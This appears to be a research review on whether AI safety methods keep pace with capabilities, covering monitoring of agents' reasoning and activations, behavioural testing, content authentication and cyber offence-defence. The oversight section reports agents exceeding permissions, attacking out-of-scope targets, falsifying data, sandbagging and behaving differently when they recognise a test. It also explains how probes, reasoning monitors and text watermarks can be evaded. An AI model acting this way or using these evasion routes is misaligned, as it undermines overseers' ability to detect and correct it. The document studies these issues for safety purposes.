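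OpenAI released the model anyway because its tests suggest that monitors could catch many highly destructive acts by looking at an agent's actions alone. It also found no sign that Astra could conceal complex reasoning inside ordinary text, so misbehaviour that requires long reasoning should still be visible. Reasoning text matters most for detecting subtle misbehaviour. If an agent deliberately does poor work on a safety experiment, its actions may look like an honest mistake. OpenAI says that if future models show similar declines, it would probably soon be much less confident that it could detect many forms of misbehaviour.

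The trend at other companies is less clear. Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind found its Gemini 4 Argon model "more challenging" to monitor than past models, but still legible and no better at controlling its reasoning than Gemini 3.1 Pro after adjusting for length. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 had slightly more control over its reasoning than Mythos Preview, but the company's internal scores for unfaithful reasoning (reasoning that does not reflect how the model reached its answer) have been improving in more powerful models.

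Outsiders often see less than the developer does. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic offers customers a setting that returns raw reasoning, while OpenAI's reasoning models return only summaries. The UK institute found that up to 80% of these summaries were missing in long simulated cybersecurity tasks with Astra. It could usually understand Astra's raw reasoning, but the reasoning was more compressed than before and had more unclear phrases.

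### Reading the activity inside the network

Interpretability could still work when a model writes nothing down. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers look for patterns in these numbers that correspond to ideas or intentions.

A probe is one of the simplest tools for this. Suppose researchers collect many honest answers and many deceptive ones from a model, and record the activations for each. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the method. The average might be (1, 2) for honest answers and (3, 1) for deceptive ones. Subtracting the first from the second gives the direction w = (2, −1), and the midpoint m is (2, 1.5). For a new activation a, the probe calculates

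score = w · (a − m)

If a is (2.8, 0.9), then a − m is (0.8, −0.6) and the score is 2 × 0.8 + (−1) × (−0.6) = 2.2. A positive score means the activation is closer to the deceptive average, so the probe flags the answer. The calculation takes little enough compute to run on every token.

It is much harder to know what the probe has detected. If most of the deceptive examples involved money, the probe may only detect talk of money. Researchers also have few confirmed examples of models deceiving people without being told to, so they often have to instruct models to deceive, and a probe that works on those examples may miss uninstructed deception. Researchers have to build a new probe for each new model. If a developer trained a model to avoid setting off the probe, the model might learn to deceive in a way the probe does not detect, just as a model can learn to evade a monitor that reads its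 reasoning.

Another method, the sparse autoencoder, does not require researchers to choose a concept in advance. They train a second, smaller network to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a direction in the dictionary, and each f is how strongly that direction is present. Training keeps almost all the f values at zero. Researchers read the passages in which each direction is strongest and guess what it represents. This can reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for. But the sum leaves part of each activation unexplained, and the researchers' guesses may be wrong.

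In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei described a race between interpretability and model intelligence. His goal for Anthropic was that interpretability could reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. Also in 2025, Korbak and colleagues wrote that reliable tools for overseeing agents would need further breakthroughs.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that the ability to inspect agents has not yet caught up with what they can do. *Beyond Training* still places the monitoring of internal activations at the research stage. OpenAI's production monitor for Astra reads the model's reasoning, actions and outputs, and OpenAI lists activation monitoring among the alternatives it is investigating. So activation monitoring, the method that could best make up for shorter reasoning, was not ready when Astra arrived. Amodei's target date has not passed, but to meet his target,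 a tool would also have to work on the newest models and at the scale of everyday use.

### Testing how an agent behaves

In a behavioural test, testers place an agent in a situation where it could misbehave and record what it does. They don't need access to the model's reasoning or activations, and they can create situations that would be too dangerous to wait for in real use.

Recent models have improved by this measure. Drawing on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether an agent exceeds its permissions when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and Astra in none. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with each model. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without approval, 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol and 34 times for Astra.

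A good result on one test may not carry over to another. The UK institute gave Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not say whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When the instructions explicitly prohibited internet access, it did so in 2 of 500. The institute's results could differ from OpenAI's zero because of the wording, the setting or the way OpenAI trained the model.

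Rare misbehaviour is also hard to find. In one simulated research task, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's rate, a test of 100 runs would have had an 84% chance of finding no falsification. Testers need more runs to measure misbehaviour as it becomes rarer. Each run also takes longer as agents take on longer tasks, and Apollo had only three days to test Astra.

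Test results are also less informative if a model suspects or knows that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. The model might behave well only because of the test, or act carelessly because it believes that nothing is real. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that the rate at which a model expressed evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental OpenAI run.

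More recent rates are higher, although the tests differ too much to compare them directly. Apollo found that Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at its second-highest tested reasoning setting, while GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7% at the same setting. Astra's rate rose to 50.6% at its maximum setting. Because of this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

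More realistic tests reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. In OpenAI's replay of staff tasks, Astra expressed awareness of being tested 9.6% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original work. In cases where neither model expressed awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. This is fairly good evidence that the improvement is real for ordinary office programming, but not that it extends to rarer and more dangerous situations.

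If a model recognises half of its tests, behaves perfectly in those and misbehaves at its normal rate in the rest, its true rate of misbehaviour is twice the measured rate. Testers could easily correct for this if they knew how many tests the model recognised, but they can count only those where it writes that it is being tested. The decline in readable reasoning therefore weakens behavioural testing too, because a falling rate of expressed awareness could mean either that models recognise fewer tests or that they no longer mention it when they do.

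### Are these methods gaining or falling behind?

Reading an agent's reasoning is falling behind what agents can do at OpenAI, where the newest model reveals less in its reasoning than the one before it. At Google and Anthropic, the method seems roughly level with capabilities or slightly behind. It is still the most useful of the three methods in daily operation, because monitors that can read an agent's reasoning do substantially better than those that see only its actions. Davies and Bearman found that none of the three companies reports on all five conditions, although for each condition, at least one of them already publishes a measure. The companies also use different tests, so their results do not show which of them is falling behind fastest.

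Interpretability lags behind agents in deployment, and there is too little evidence to say whether it is catching up. It has no equivalent of the time horizon used to measure agents' progress, so promising research results can't show whether the gap is closing, or how quickly. The clearest sign that it is catching up would be a company using activations to detect misbehaviour that its monitors of text and actions had missed.

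Behavioural testing is falling behind as a source of evidence, even though newer models pass more tests. These models also more often detect that they are being tested, and their remaining failures are rare enough that a few days of testing can easily miss them. Giving outside testers longer access and using scenarios drawn from real work would help, and neither requires a scientific breakthrough.

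## Is content authentication keeping up with synthetic media?

Someone who comes across a video online often doesn't know whether AI made it, and usually has only the file to examine. Content authentication means finding out where a file came from, mainly through a signed record attached to the file, a hidden signal in the content, or software that looks for traces left by an AI generator. These methods matter more as people get worse at recognising synthetic media, meaning text, images, sound and video that AI has generated or substantially altered.

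### Can people tell the difference without help?

In recent experiments, people did little better than guessing at telling real video from AI-generated video. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026) showed 87 people 18 real clips and 18 AI-generated ones, and asked them to label each clip as real or AI-generated. The participants were right 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. They recognised 79% of the clips that AI had animated from a still image, 49% of those in which AI had extended the edges of existing footage, and 43% of those that AI had generated from a written description. They took clips of this last kind for real 57% of the time, nearly as often as they did real footage (64%).

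AI-generated voices and text are at least as difficult to recognise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which listeners mistook AI voice clones for the real speaker in 80% of cases. In another study, people talked with OpenAI's GPT-4o for five minutes and mistook its text for a human's 77% of the time. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may well do better. Content that combines video, sound and text seems easier to recognise than sound or text alone.

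People may be worse at spotting fakes in everyday life than in experiments, because participants know that some items are fake. Outside experiments, though, people can look up the context and ask others. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) reviews evidence that people and detection software make different mistakes, and that groups of people who can see the software's result can do better together.

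It is harder to say how much harm synthetic media cause. Individual cases show that harm occurs, but not how common it is. In Sweden, for example, fraudsters used AI-generated images of a fund company's founder to cheat an investor out of 600,000 kronor, according to Dagens PS's *2 december* (2026).

Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, examined 400 recent posts found on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube with search terms such as "flood", "war" and "trump". They classified 43 (11%) as deepfakes, meaning realistic synthetic content that could pass as authentic, whether or not it was meant to deceive. The deepfakes in their wider sample had a median of 160,000 views and included invented war footage, sexual content and many depictions of politicians. The 11% is not a rate for the platforms as a whole, and it may leave out the most convincing fakes, since the researchers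 counted only posts with clear visual signs of generation or manipulation.

### Provenance metadata

Provenance metadata is a signed record, attached to a file, of how it was made and edited. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and several camera makers. C2PA records are also called Content Credentials.

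When someone takes a picture with a C2PA camera, the camera calculates a short fingerprint from the image data. Almost any change to the data would produce a different fingerprint. The camera puts the fingerprint into a record with details such as the time and the camera model, and signs the record with a secret key. If the photographer crops the picture in an editing program that supports C2PA, the program adds a record of the crop and a new fingerprint, and signs those too. Anyone who receives the picture can use free software to recalculate the fingerprint, compare it with the one in the record, and check the signature against a certificate that shows who issued it. An AI image generator can sign its output in the same way and state that AI made the image.

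Ordinary photo metadata can list a date and a camera, but anyone can edit it without leaving a trace. If the record is signed, tampering breaks the signature, as *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) explains. A valid signature still doesn't prove that a picture is truthful, because a camera will sign a photograph of a staged scene. Viewers have to decide whether they trust the signer, and fact-checking is needed to establish whether a claim made with the picture is true.

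The standard also guarantees less than some of its supporters have suggested. According to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), software that follows the specification can detect changes to the record and to certain parts of the file, but signers can exclude other parts from the check. The paper argues that a provenance system should detect a change anywhere in the file.

A more common problem is that screenshots, file conversion and most upload processes remove the record. Attaching one is also voluntary. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that a C2PA record is evidence of origin when present and "silent when absent". A missing record therefore doesn't distinguish a fake from a genuine photograph that lost its record.

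### Watermarks

A watermark can survive some of these losses because it is part of the content. An image generator can make tiny changes across the whole picture that people can't see but software can recognise as a pattern. Google's SynthID watermarks images, audio and video from Google's own tools, and OpenAI also uses it for images. EBU Spotlight reports that heavy compression or editing can make the watermark hard to detect.

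A text watermark has to be in the choice of words, since there are no pixels to adjust. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and…". Both "overcast" and "grey" would fit, and a language model normally picks between them with a random number. With a watermark, the number is computed from a secret key and the preceding few words. This leads to "overcast" in some sentences and "grey" in others, so readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can repeat the calculation and count how often the words match the result.

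As a simplified example, suppose a passage has 100 places where two words would do equally well. A human writer will match the key in about 50 of them by chance. A detector that flags every passage with at least 62 matches will wrongly flag about 1% of human passages. An unedited watermarked passage will match in all 100 places.

Editing weakens the signal because a changed word no longer follows the key and also alters the calculation for the next few words. If the key uses the four preceding words, a match is certain only where a word and the four before it are all unchanged. After someone changes a random 10% of the words, 0.9⁵, or 59%, of words still meet that condition. Half of the rest match by chance, so the expected total is about 80 matches per 100 words, and the detector still flags the passage. After changes to 25% of the words, only 24% meet the condition. The expected total falls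 to 62, and the detector flags the passage about half the time.

OpenAI's tests of its own method, textGrain, show a steeper fall, probably because few choices in real text are this evenly balanced. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (2026) reports that with a target of 1% false alarms, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token passages. In a separate test on 400-token passages, changing 10% of the words lowered the detection rate from about 92% to 66%, and changing 25% lowered it to 17%. Detection was much less reliable on mathematics, where the writer has fewer words to choose from.

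Reading a watermark also requires the right key. Anthropic's key can show that Claude probably had a part in a text, but it can't show that a person wrote it or identify text from another company's model. A teacher checking an essay would need every company's detector, and OpenAI is initially giving access to its text detector only to approved researchers and expert organisations. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations.

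### Detectors

Unlike signed records and watermarks, detectors don't depend on the maker of the generator. To build one, researchers collect many real and fake examples and train a network to tell them apart. The network may learn, for instance, to spot the slight irregularities that one face-swapping program leaves where the new face meets the neck.

Detection is difficult because different programs may leave different irregularities. In *Attribution-Guided Multimodal Deepfake Detection via Cross-Modal Forensic Fingerprints* (2026), researchers trained a detector on videos from three face-swapping and lip-syncing tools, then tested it on collections from other generators. It recognised more than 92% of the real videos in all but one case, but it was consistently poor at recognising the fakes, classifying as real those that lacked the traces it had learned.

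The same weakness shows up with material from social media. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that open-source detectors lost roughly half of their AUC on Deepfake-Eval-2024, a test set of deepfakes that people shared online in 2024. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a random fake a higher suspicion score than a random real item, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. A detector that loses half of a nearly perfect score is close to guessing. Commercial systems did better, but none reached 90% accuracy, and *VendorBench-100* (2026) notes that their results were markedly below their sellers' claims.

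Some newer detectors hold up much better. In *Deepfake Detection that Generalizes Across Benchmarks*, Yermakov, Cech and colleagues (2025) adjusted only 0.03% of the parameters of a large general-purpose image model and tested the result on 14 datasets from 2019 to 2025. They found that later datasets were not always harder, and that detectors trained on older but varied examples could still do well. Training on real and fake versions of the same video helped, because the detector then couldn't rely on differences in lighting or background. *Interpretable Deepfake Detection in Videos via Explicit Forensic Features and Temporal Modeling* (2026) reports that another detector reached 93.8% and 89.4% accuracy on two datasets not used in its training. Both datasets are several years old, so these results are weak evidence of how well it would detect videos from the latest generators.

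Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers test detectors. *UniGADD* (2026) leaves one generator out of the training data and tests the detector on it, with good results, but that generator may work much like the ones used in training. Detectors have more trouble when the new generator belongs to a different family, as *μFlow* (2026) shows for images of faces. The detector in *μFlow* trains only on real images and looks for departures from them, so it needs no examples from new generators. This may be a better way to keep up with generators than collecting fakes from each one.

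Even a good detector would raise many false alarms where fakes are rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 videos are fake and that a detector correctly classifies 90% of the fakes and 90% of the real videos. It will flag 90 fakes and 990 real videos, so about 92% of its alarms will be wrong. A newsroom can investigate each alarm before it publishes, but a platform that labels videos automatically can't, and a false label is often hard to remove. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) studied platforms' policies and found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let people appeal when human work was labelled as AI-generated.

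### How often do the protections reach viewers?

Companies invented the main signing and watermarking methods some time ago, but people have been slow to benefit. Leica released the first consumer camera with C2PA signing in October 2023. *Dream machine* (2026) lists later support in professional cameras from Sony, Nikon and Canon, and in editing programs such as Photoshop. AI generators have adopted signing more widely. Rijsbosch and colleagues tested ten popular AI tools in September 2026. Six attached verifiable C2PA records, three attached simpler metadata, and one added only a visible mark.

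Content authentication helps viewers only if the generator marks the file, the mark survives until upload, the platform reads it, and the platform shows a label. If each step worked 80% of the time, viewers would see a label on 0.8⁴, or 41%, of AI-generated posts.

Auditors have measured the last two steps by uploading AI-generated files. By October 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, had published 516 such posts on five platforms, which labelled 169 of them, or about a third. It repeated the test with more than 200 images and videos for *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* in March 2026. Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded 17 files from ten tools in September, though only the eight videos could be uploaded to YouTube. The platforms labelled 36 of their 59 uploads, or 61%.

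| Platform | Share labelled by March 2026 (Indicator) | Share labelled in September 2026 (Rijsbosch and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% | 82% |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% |
| YouTube | About half | 63% |
| X | Not tested | 41% |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |

The two audits used different files, so the columns are not strictly comparable. Indicator used only tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. But Instagram also labelled all five of the files that Rijsbosch and colleagues had made with those companies' tools, so its improvement is probably real.

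Many labelling failures have simple causes. After Indicator's audit in March, IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* found that Meta's AI tool marked its images with a metadata field that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not read. In September, OpenAI's files carried ordinary metadata, a C2PA record and a SynthID watermark, but TikTok and YouTube still labelled none of the files. Labels can also be hard to find. On Instagram, 40% of the AI labels that Rijsbosch and colleagues recorded appeared only in the post's description, which takes one or two clicks to open.

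Platforms also removed most of the original records from the files they published, so copies that people downloaded and shared elsewhere usually lacked them. The signals that Google's and OpenAI's own tools detect often survived. Combining a watermark with a signed record therefore helps even when nobody is trying to hide a file's origin.

The labelling rate was lower for posts that the researchers had not made. Only 14 of the 43 deepfakes on sensitive topics (33%) had a platform label. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 20% and 47%. Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest that the people behind such posts may be more likely to remove the signals, or less likely to disclose that they used AI.

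People who want to deceive can also choose a generator that doesn't mark its output. Two of the video generators in the experiment by Sarfraz and colleagues, LTX Video and Wan VACE, are open-weight, which means anyone can download the model's parameters and run it on their own computer. Developers can include a watermark in the software, but users can run it without one. For videos from these models, platforms have to rely on detectors or on the person who posts the video to disclose that it is synthetic.

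Authentication is therefore catching up for content from large companies whose users aren't trying to deceive anyone. It still trails the generators when users do intend to deceive, because the methods that work best need the deceiver's cooperation, and the method that doesn't need it is the least reliable on new generators. YouTube introduced its own detection system in May 2026, and the share of labelled posts among its newest uploads then rose sharply, which is a hopeful sign. Rijsbosch and colleagues think the two may be connected, but they can't tell how many of the labels are correct.

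### What the law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable form. Organisations that publish deepfakes must also disclose them visibly. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments passed in July, gave providers of generators already on the market until 2 December to start marking their output. CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* describes an earlier version that would have given them until February 2027.

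That grace period has ended. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, puts the maximum fine for failing to mark output at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The amendments also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover.

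California's AI Transparency Act began to apply on the same day in August. According to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), it covers generative AI services with more than a million monthly users. These services must put a hidden mark in images, video and audio, offer users a visible label, and provide a free detection tool. The Act does not cover text. *California Assembly Bill 853* sets later dates for platforms and device makers.

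| Date | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | New generators must mark their output; organisations must disclose deepfakes | Large AI services must mark images, video and audio and provide a detection tool |
| 2 December 2026 | Older generators must mark their output; ban on systems that make non-consensual intimate images | No change |
| 1 January 2027 | No change | Large platforms must check posts for standard provenance data |
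| 1 January 2028 | No change | New cameras and recorders must offer users the option of a hidden mark |

California's rule for platforms addresses a weak point in European law. The AI Act requires companies to mark content but doesn't require platforms to read the marks. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to reduce serious risks to society, but it lists labelling as only one measure they might take. The AI Act also exempts people from disclosing deepfakes they make for purely personal purposes, and this exemption may cover much of what individuals post.

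A voluntary code of practice explains how companies can comply, and about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July. For everything except text, it generally calls for at least two layers of marking, such as a signed record and a watermark. Text also needs a watermark, unless it is very short. Anthropic and OpenAI announced text watermarks in response to the European rules. OpenAI had decided against one for ChatGPT in 2024, when almost 30% of the users it surveyed said they would use the service less if it had one.

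Enforcement is less certain. The Swedish authority that checks AI marking has a mandate only until the end of 2026, and Dagens PS reports that its successor's instructions do not mention supervision under the AI Act. The tools that the laws call for may also fall short. In August, Indicator looked for detectors from thirteen companies, found them for six, and fooled all but one. The audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues took place only seven weeks after the European duty began, and before the duty applied to older generators, so it can't measure the law's full effect.

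### When people doubt real footage

Convincing fakes also make it easier to deny what really happened. A politician caught on video can claim the recording is AI-generated, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. Viewers already doubt real footage, judging it to be AI-generated 36% of the time in the experiment by Sarfraz and colleagues.

Labels on AI content do little to help an honest witness here, and may mislead viewers. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite research in which labelling some synthetic posts made people more likely to believe misleading posts that had no label. Suppose 20 of 100 videos about a war are fake, and a platform labels a third of the fakes and none of the real videos. About 14% of the unlabelled videos will still be fake, so the lack of a label is only a weak reason to trust a video. If the platform labelled 90% of the fakes, about 2.4% of the unlabelled videos would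 be fake.

Detectors can't prove that a video is real either, because a video that passes may come from a generator whose output the detector can't recognize. A record signed during recording is better evidence, since a witness can use it to show that the footage came from a particular camera and that nobody has since changed the protected parts of the file.

The objection is that this protection goes first to people with the right equipment. If courts and newspapers come to expect signed footage, they may distrust a bystander who films police violence on an old phone, while an official agency with new cameras gains credibility. People filming under a repressive government may also fear that signed footage could identify them.

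Supporters of the standard can reply that a missing signature shouldn't count as evidence either way, since most genuine recordings don't have one. Investigators can still compare several recordings of the same event, check the location and interview the person who filmed it. A signed record also doesn't have to name anyone, and Anthropic's credentials, for example, contain no information about the user. These replies are sound as advice to courts and journalists, but ordinary viewers may not follow them, and they become harder to follow as signatures become more common. Making signing available on cheap devices would reduce the inequality. California's rule will do this only for devices first produced for sale there from 2028, and people will keep using older phones for years.

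## Does AI help defenders as fast as attackers in computer security and biology?

Attackers and defenders in computer security often both want AI to find the flaws in a program. Knowledge of viruses is also dual-use, because it can help people design vaccines or make weapons. Which side gains more depends on how much each can discover and how quickly defenders can act on what they learn.

People also mean different things by the offence-defence balance. It can refer to the incentive to attack, the relative cost of attack and defence, or how much damage an attack does. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) concludes that deciding which side is ahead is probably less useful than finding technology and policy that push the balance towards defence.

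### How growing investment shifts the balance

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. In their model of computer security, a program contains N flaws. An attacker finds A of them at random, and the defender independently finds D. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has not found it, in which case security specialists call it a zero-day. The expected number of zero-days is

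E[S] = min(N, A) × [N − min(N, D)] / N

Suppose there are 100 flaws. If each side finds 10, the defender will on average have found only one of the attacker's 10, which leaves the attacker with nine zero-days. If each side finds 50, the attacker has 25 zero-days. If each finds 90, the number falls to nine, and if each finds all 100, to zero. Equal growth in effort therefore helps the attacker until both sides have found half of the flaws, and helps the defender after that.

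Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions. A wall along half of a border helps little, because the attacker can go around it, while a wall along the whole border is much more than twice as useful. The pattern appears when the defender can stop attacks at any fully defended point and can eventually defend every point, but the attacker can exploit gaps until then.

In some fields, more investment by both sides does not help defenders. In missile defence, for example, defenders probably can't fill the sky with interceptors, because the interceptors would get in each other's way. If each incoming missile faces one interceptor with a 90% chance of hitting it, one missile in ten gets through on average, so the damage increases as both sides build more.

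In the model, better tools for finding flaws have the same effect as more investment by both sides. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought the short-run effect of automation was ambiguous. More discovery may help attackers at first, but different automated tools may also find the same flaws, which helps defenders. In the long run, they expected defenders to gain decisively if defenders could find most of the flaws in their systems faster than programmers added new ones.

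The security researcher Eric Rescorla was more pessimistic, arguing in 2005 that defenders rarely find the same flaws as attackers, so their searching does little to protect anyone. His argument matches the model at low levels of effort, where the defender finds one in ten of the flaws the attacker finds. It no longer holds if AI lets defenders find nearly every flaw.

### How quickly are AI models getting better at attacks?

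As recently as February 2026, AI systems could not reliably carry out a long cyberattack. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) described systems that lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple errors. One AI company had reported that an attacker used its models to automate 80–90% of the work of an intrusion, but people still made the critical decisions.

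In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates how quickly the leading models' 80% time horizon on cybersecurity tasks is growing. In November 2025, AISI estimated that it was doubling every eight months, which is 2.8-fold growth a year. By February 2026, AISI had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, which is almost sixfold growth a year. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted.

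It is hard to say how much better. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time and GPT-5.5 completed five, so the test can't measure the limits of their abilities. AISI also limits the amount of text a model may process on each task, to keep results comparable over time, and this understates what the models can do. The estimate of the earlier trend is more reliable, since leaving out any single model moves it only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

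AISI also runs simulated attacks on small company networks. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack from start to finish, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. By May, a newer version of the model had completed it in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. The newer version also completed a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts.

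These networks have no active defences, and the model starts with access to them. The results show that models can now sustain a long attack, but not that they could get past security staff and alarms. It is also unclear how much AI has increased real attacks. Ransomware and data theft rose between 2024 and 2025, but Bengio and colleagues thought AI was probably a secondary cause, and better detection could explain part of any increase.

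If AI makes attackers faster, even a small change in their speed relative to defenders could make attacks much more likely to succeed. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) compares how quickly defenders detect an intruder with how quickly the intruder gets past each layer of defence. In a simplified version, defenders detect intruders at rate λ, an intruder needs time τ to get past each of n layers, and the chance of getting through undetected is e^(−nλτ). With five layers and λτ = 1, about one attempt in 148 succeeds. If AI halves τ, about one in 12 succeeds, and the defender would need ten layers to restore the original odds.

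Defenders can also slow attackers down by requiring a person to approve risky actions, limiting the speed of transfers, or locking an account after suspicious behaviour. Many attackers already work more slowly than they could because fast activity sets off alarms.

### From finding a flaw to installing the repair

AI has made defenders much better at finding software flaws. In the August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US military research agency DARPA, AI systems searched real software for flaws that the organisers had planted. Bengio and colleagues report that the systems found 77% of these flaws, as well as some that nobody had planted. By DARPA's count, the systems repaired 43 of the 54 planted flaws they found, and submitted their repairs in an average of 45 minutes.

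The discovery of software flaws accelerated again in 2026. In the research priorities from the Singapore meeting, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) write that new models abruptly increased the number of real flaws found in some critical software by over 1,000%. That figure covers only discovery. Someone still has to confirm each flaw, write and test a repair, release it, and install it on the affected machines.

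Installing repairs is much slower than discovering flaws. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that, during the year, organisations fully repaired only about 54% of known flaws in equipment that connects company networks to the internet, such as firewalls. The median repair took 32 days. Even if an AI system writes a repair in 45 minutes instead of a week, the machines stay exposed until their owners install it.

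Garfinkel and Dafoe's model leaves this step out because it counts a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it. If instead only a share p of the flaws the defender finds are repaired on the target's machines before an attack, the attacker can expect to have A(1 − pD/N) usable flaws. The table shows the result for a program with 100 flaws.

| Flaws that each side finds | Usable flaws if all repairs arrive in time | If 80% arrive in time | If 50% arrive in time |
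|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.2 | 9.5 |
| 50 | 25 | 30 | 37.5 |
| 90 | 9 | 25.2 | 49.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 20 | 50 |

If half or fewer of the repairs arrive in time, attackers have more usable flaws whenever both sides get better at finding them. At Verizon's 54%, attackers would keep gaining until both sides had found about 93% of the flaws. This is only a rough guide, because real attackers don't use every flaw they find and the 54% applies to one kind of equipment. But it suggests that installing repairs faster may now help defenders more than finding flaws faster.

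*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) examines organisations that adopt defences late, which are usually not the companies that write the software. The largest technology firms pay for the newest protection, and everyone who uses their phones or cloud services gets some of the benefit. But many of their customers also run their own programs, which no outside supplier will repair. A hospital with a 15-year-old booking system may have to find someone who understands the code, test the repair without interrupting care, and pay for both.

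Defenders in critical sectors also need to know that an AI tool won't break anything, whereas an attacker whose tool fails can try again. Defenders have no standard way to check a tool for this risk, which Bengio and colleagues identify as a barrier to adoption.

Programmers can avoid constant repairs by writing software that lacks certain flaws from the beginning. In formal verification, they state precisely what a program must do, then prove mathematically that it does so for every possible input. A small, well-tested program checks the proof, so it doesn't matter whether a person or an AI wrote the proof. This makes verification a good use for AI systems that are capable but not fully trustworthy. But the proof covers only what the programmers stated, and it can't stop an employee from giving away a password.

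A cheaper approach is to rewrite old programs in languages that rule out common memory errors. DARPA's TRACTOR project aims to automate this by translating C programs into Rust. Both approaches could remove whole classes of flaw, which would bring defenders closer to the point where they have the advantage in the model. But organisations would still have to replace the old software, which may take longer than installing a patch.

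Other defences work even if nobody has found the flaw. An organisation can divide its network so that an intruder in one part can't reach the rest, and keep offline backups so that it can recover without paying a ransom. Bengio and colleagues treat such measures as part of resilience, meaning society's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to harm. They describe procedures for responding to cybersecurity incidents as relatively mature, but find little concrete evidence of how well resilience measures work against AI-related threats.

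### Can defenders get a head start?

Differential access means giving defenders a capability earlier, or in fuller form, than the general public. Anthropic tried this with Mythos Preview, which it first released only to critical industry partners because of the model's cybersecurity risks, as Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance between AI safety narratives* recounts. Partners could look for flaws in their own products before attackers had a similar model.

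OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra's cyber features rather than the whole model. In September 2026, it classified Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability, the highest in its safety framework. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, while a small group of testers can use the full capabilities. OpenAI plans to expand access and loosen the cyber safeguards through a programme called Daybreak, according to its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. Restricting only these features lets the public use the model for everything else, but it relies on safeguards that can identify dangerous requests. A request to find flaws in a program may look the same whether it comes from the program's developer or an intruder.

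The head start lasts until attackers get a comparable model that nobody controls, often an open-weight one. Developers can't recall such a model after release, and users can remove its safeguards by training it further (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025).

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. AISI published its first results for Mythos Preview in April 2026, so if the gap stays at four to seven months, an open model would match Mythos Preview between August and November.

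Four months is not long for the work defenders have to do. Suppose partners need two months to search their products and confirm what they find, and another month to write, test and release patches. If half of users install the patches within a month, the other half are still exposed when the four months end. With seven months, they would have three more months to install them.

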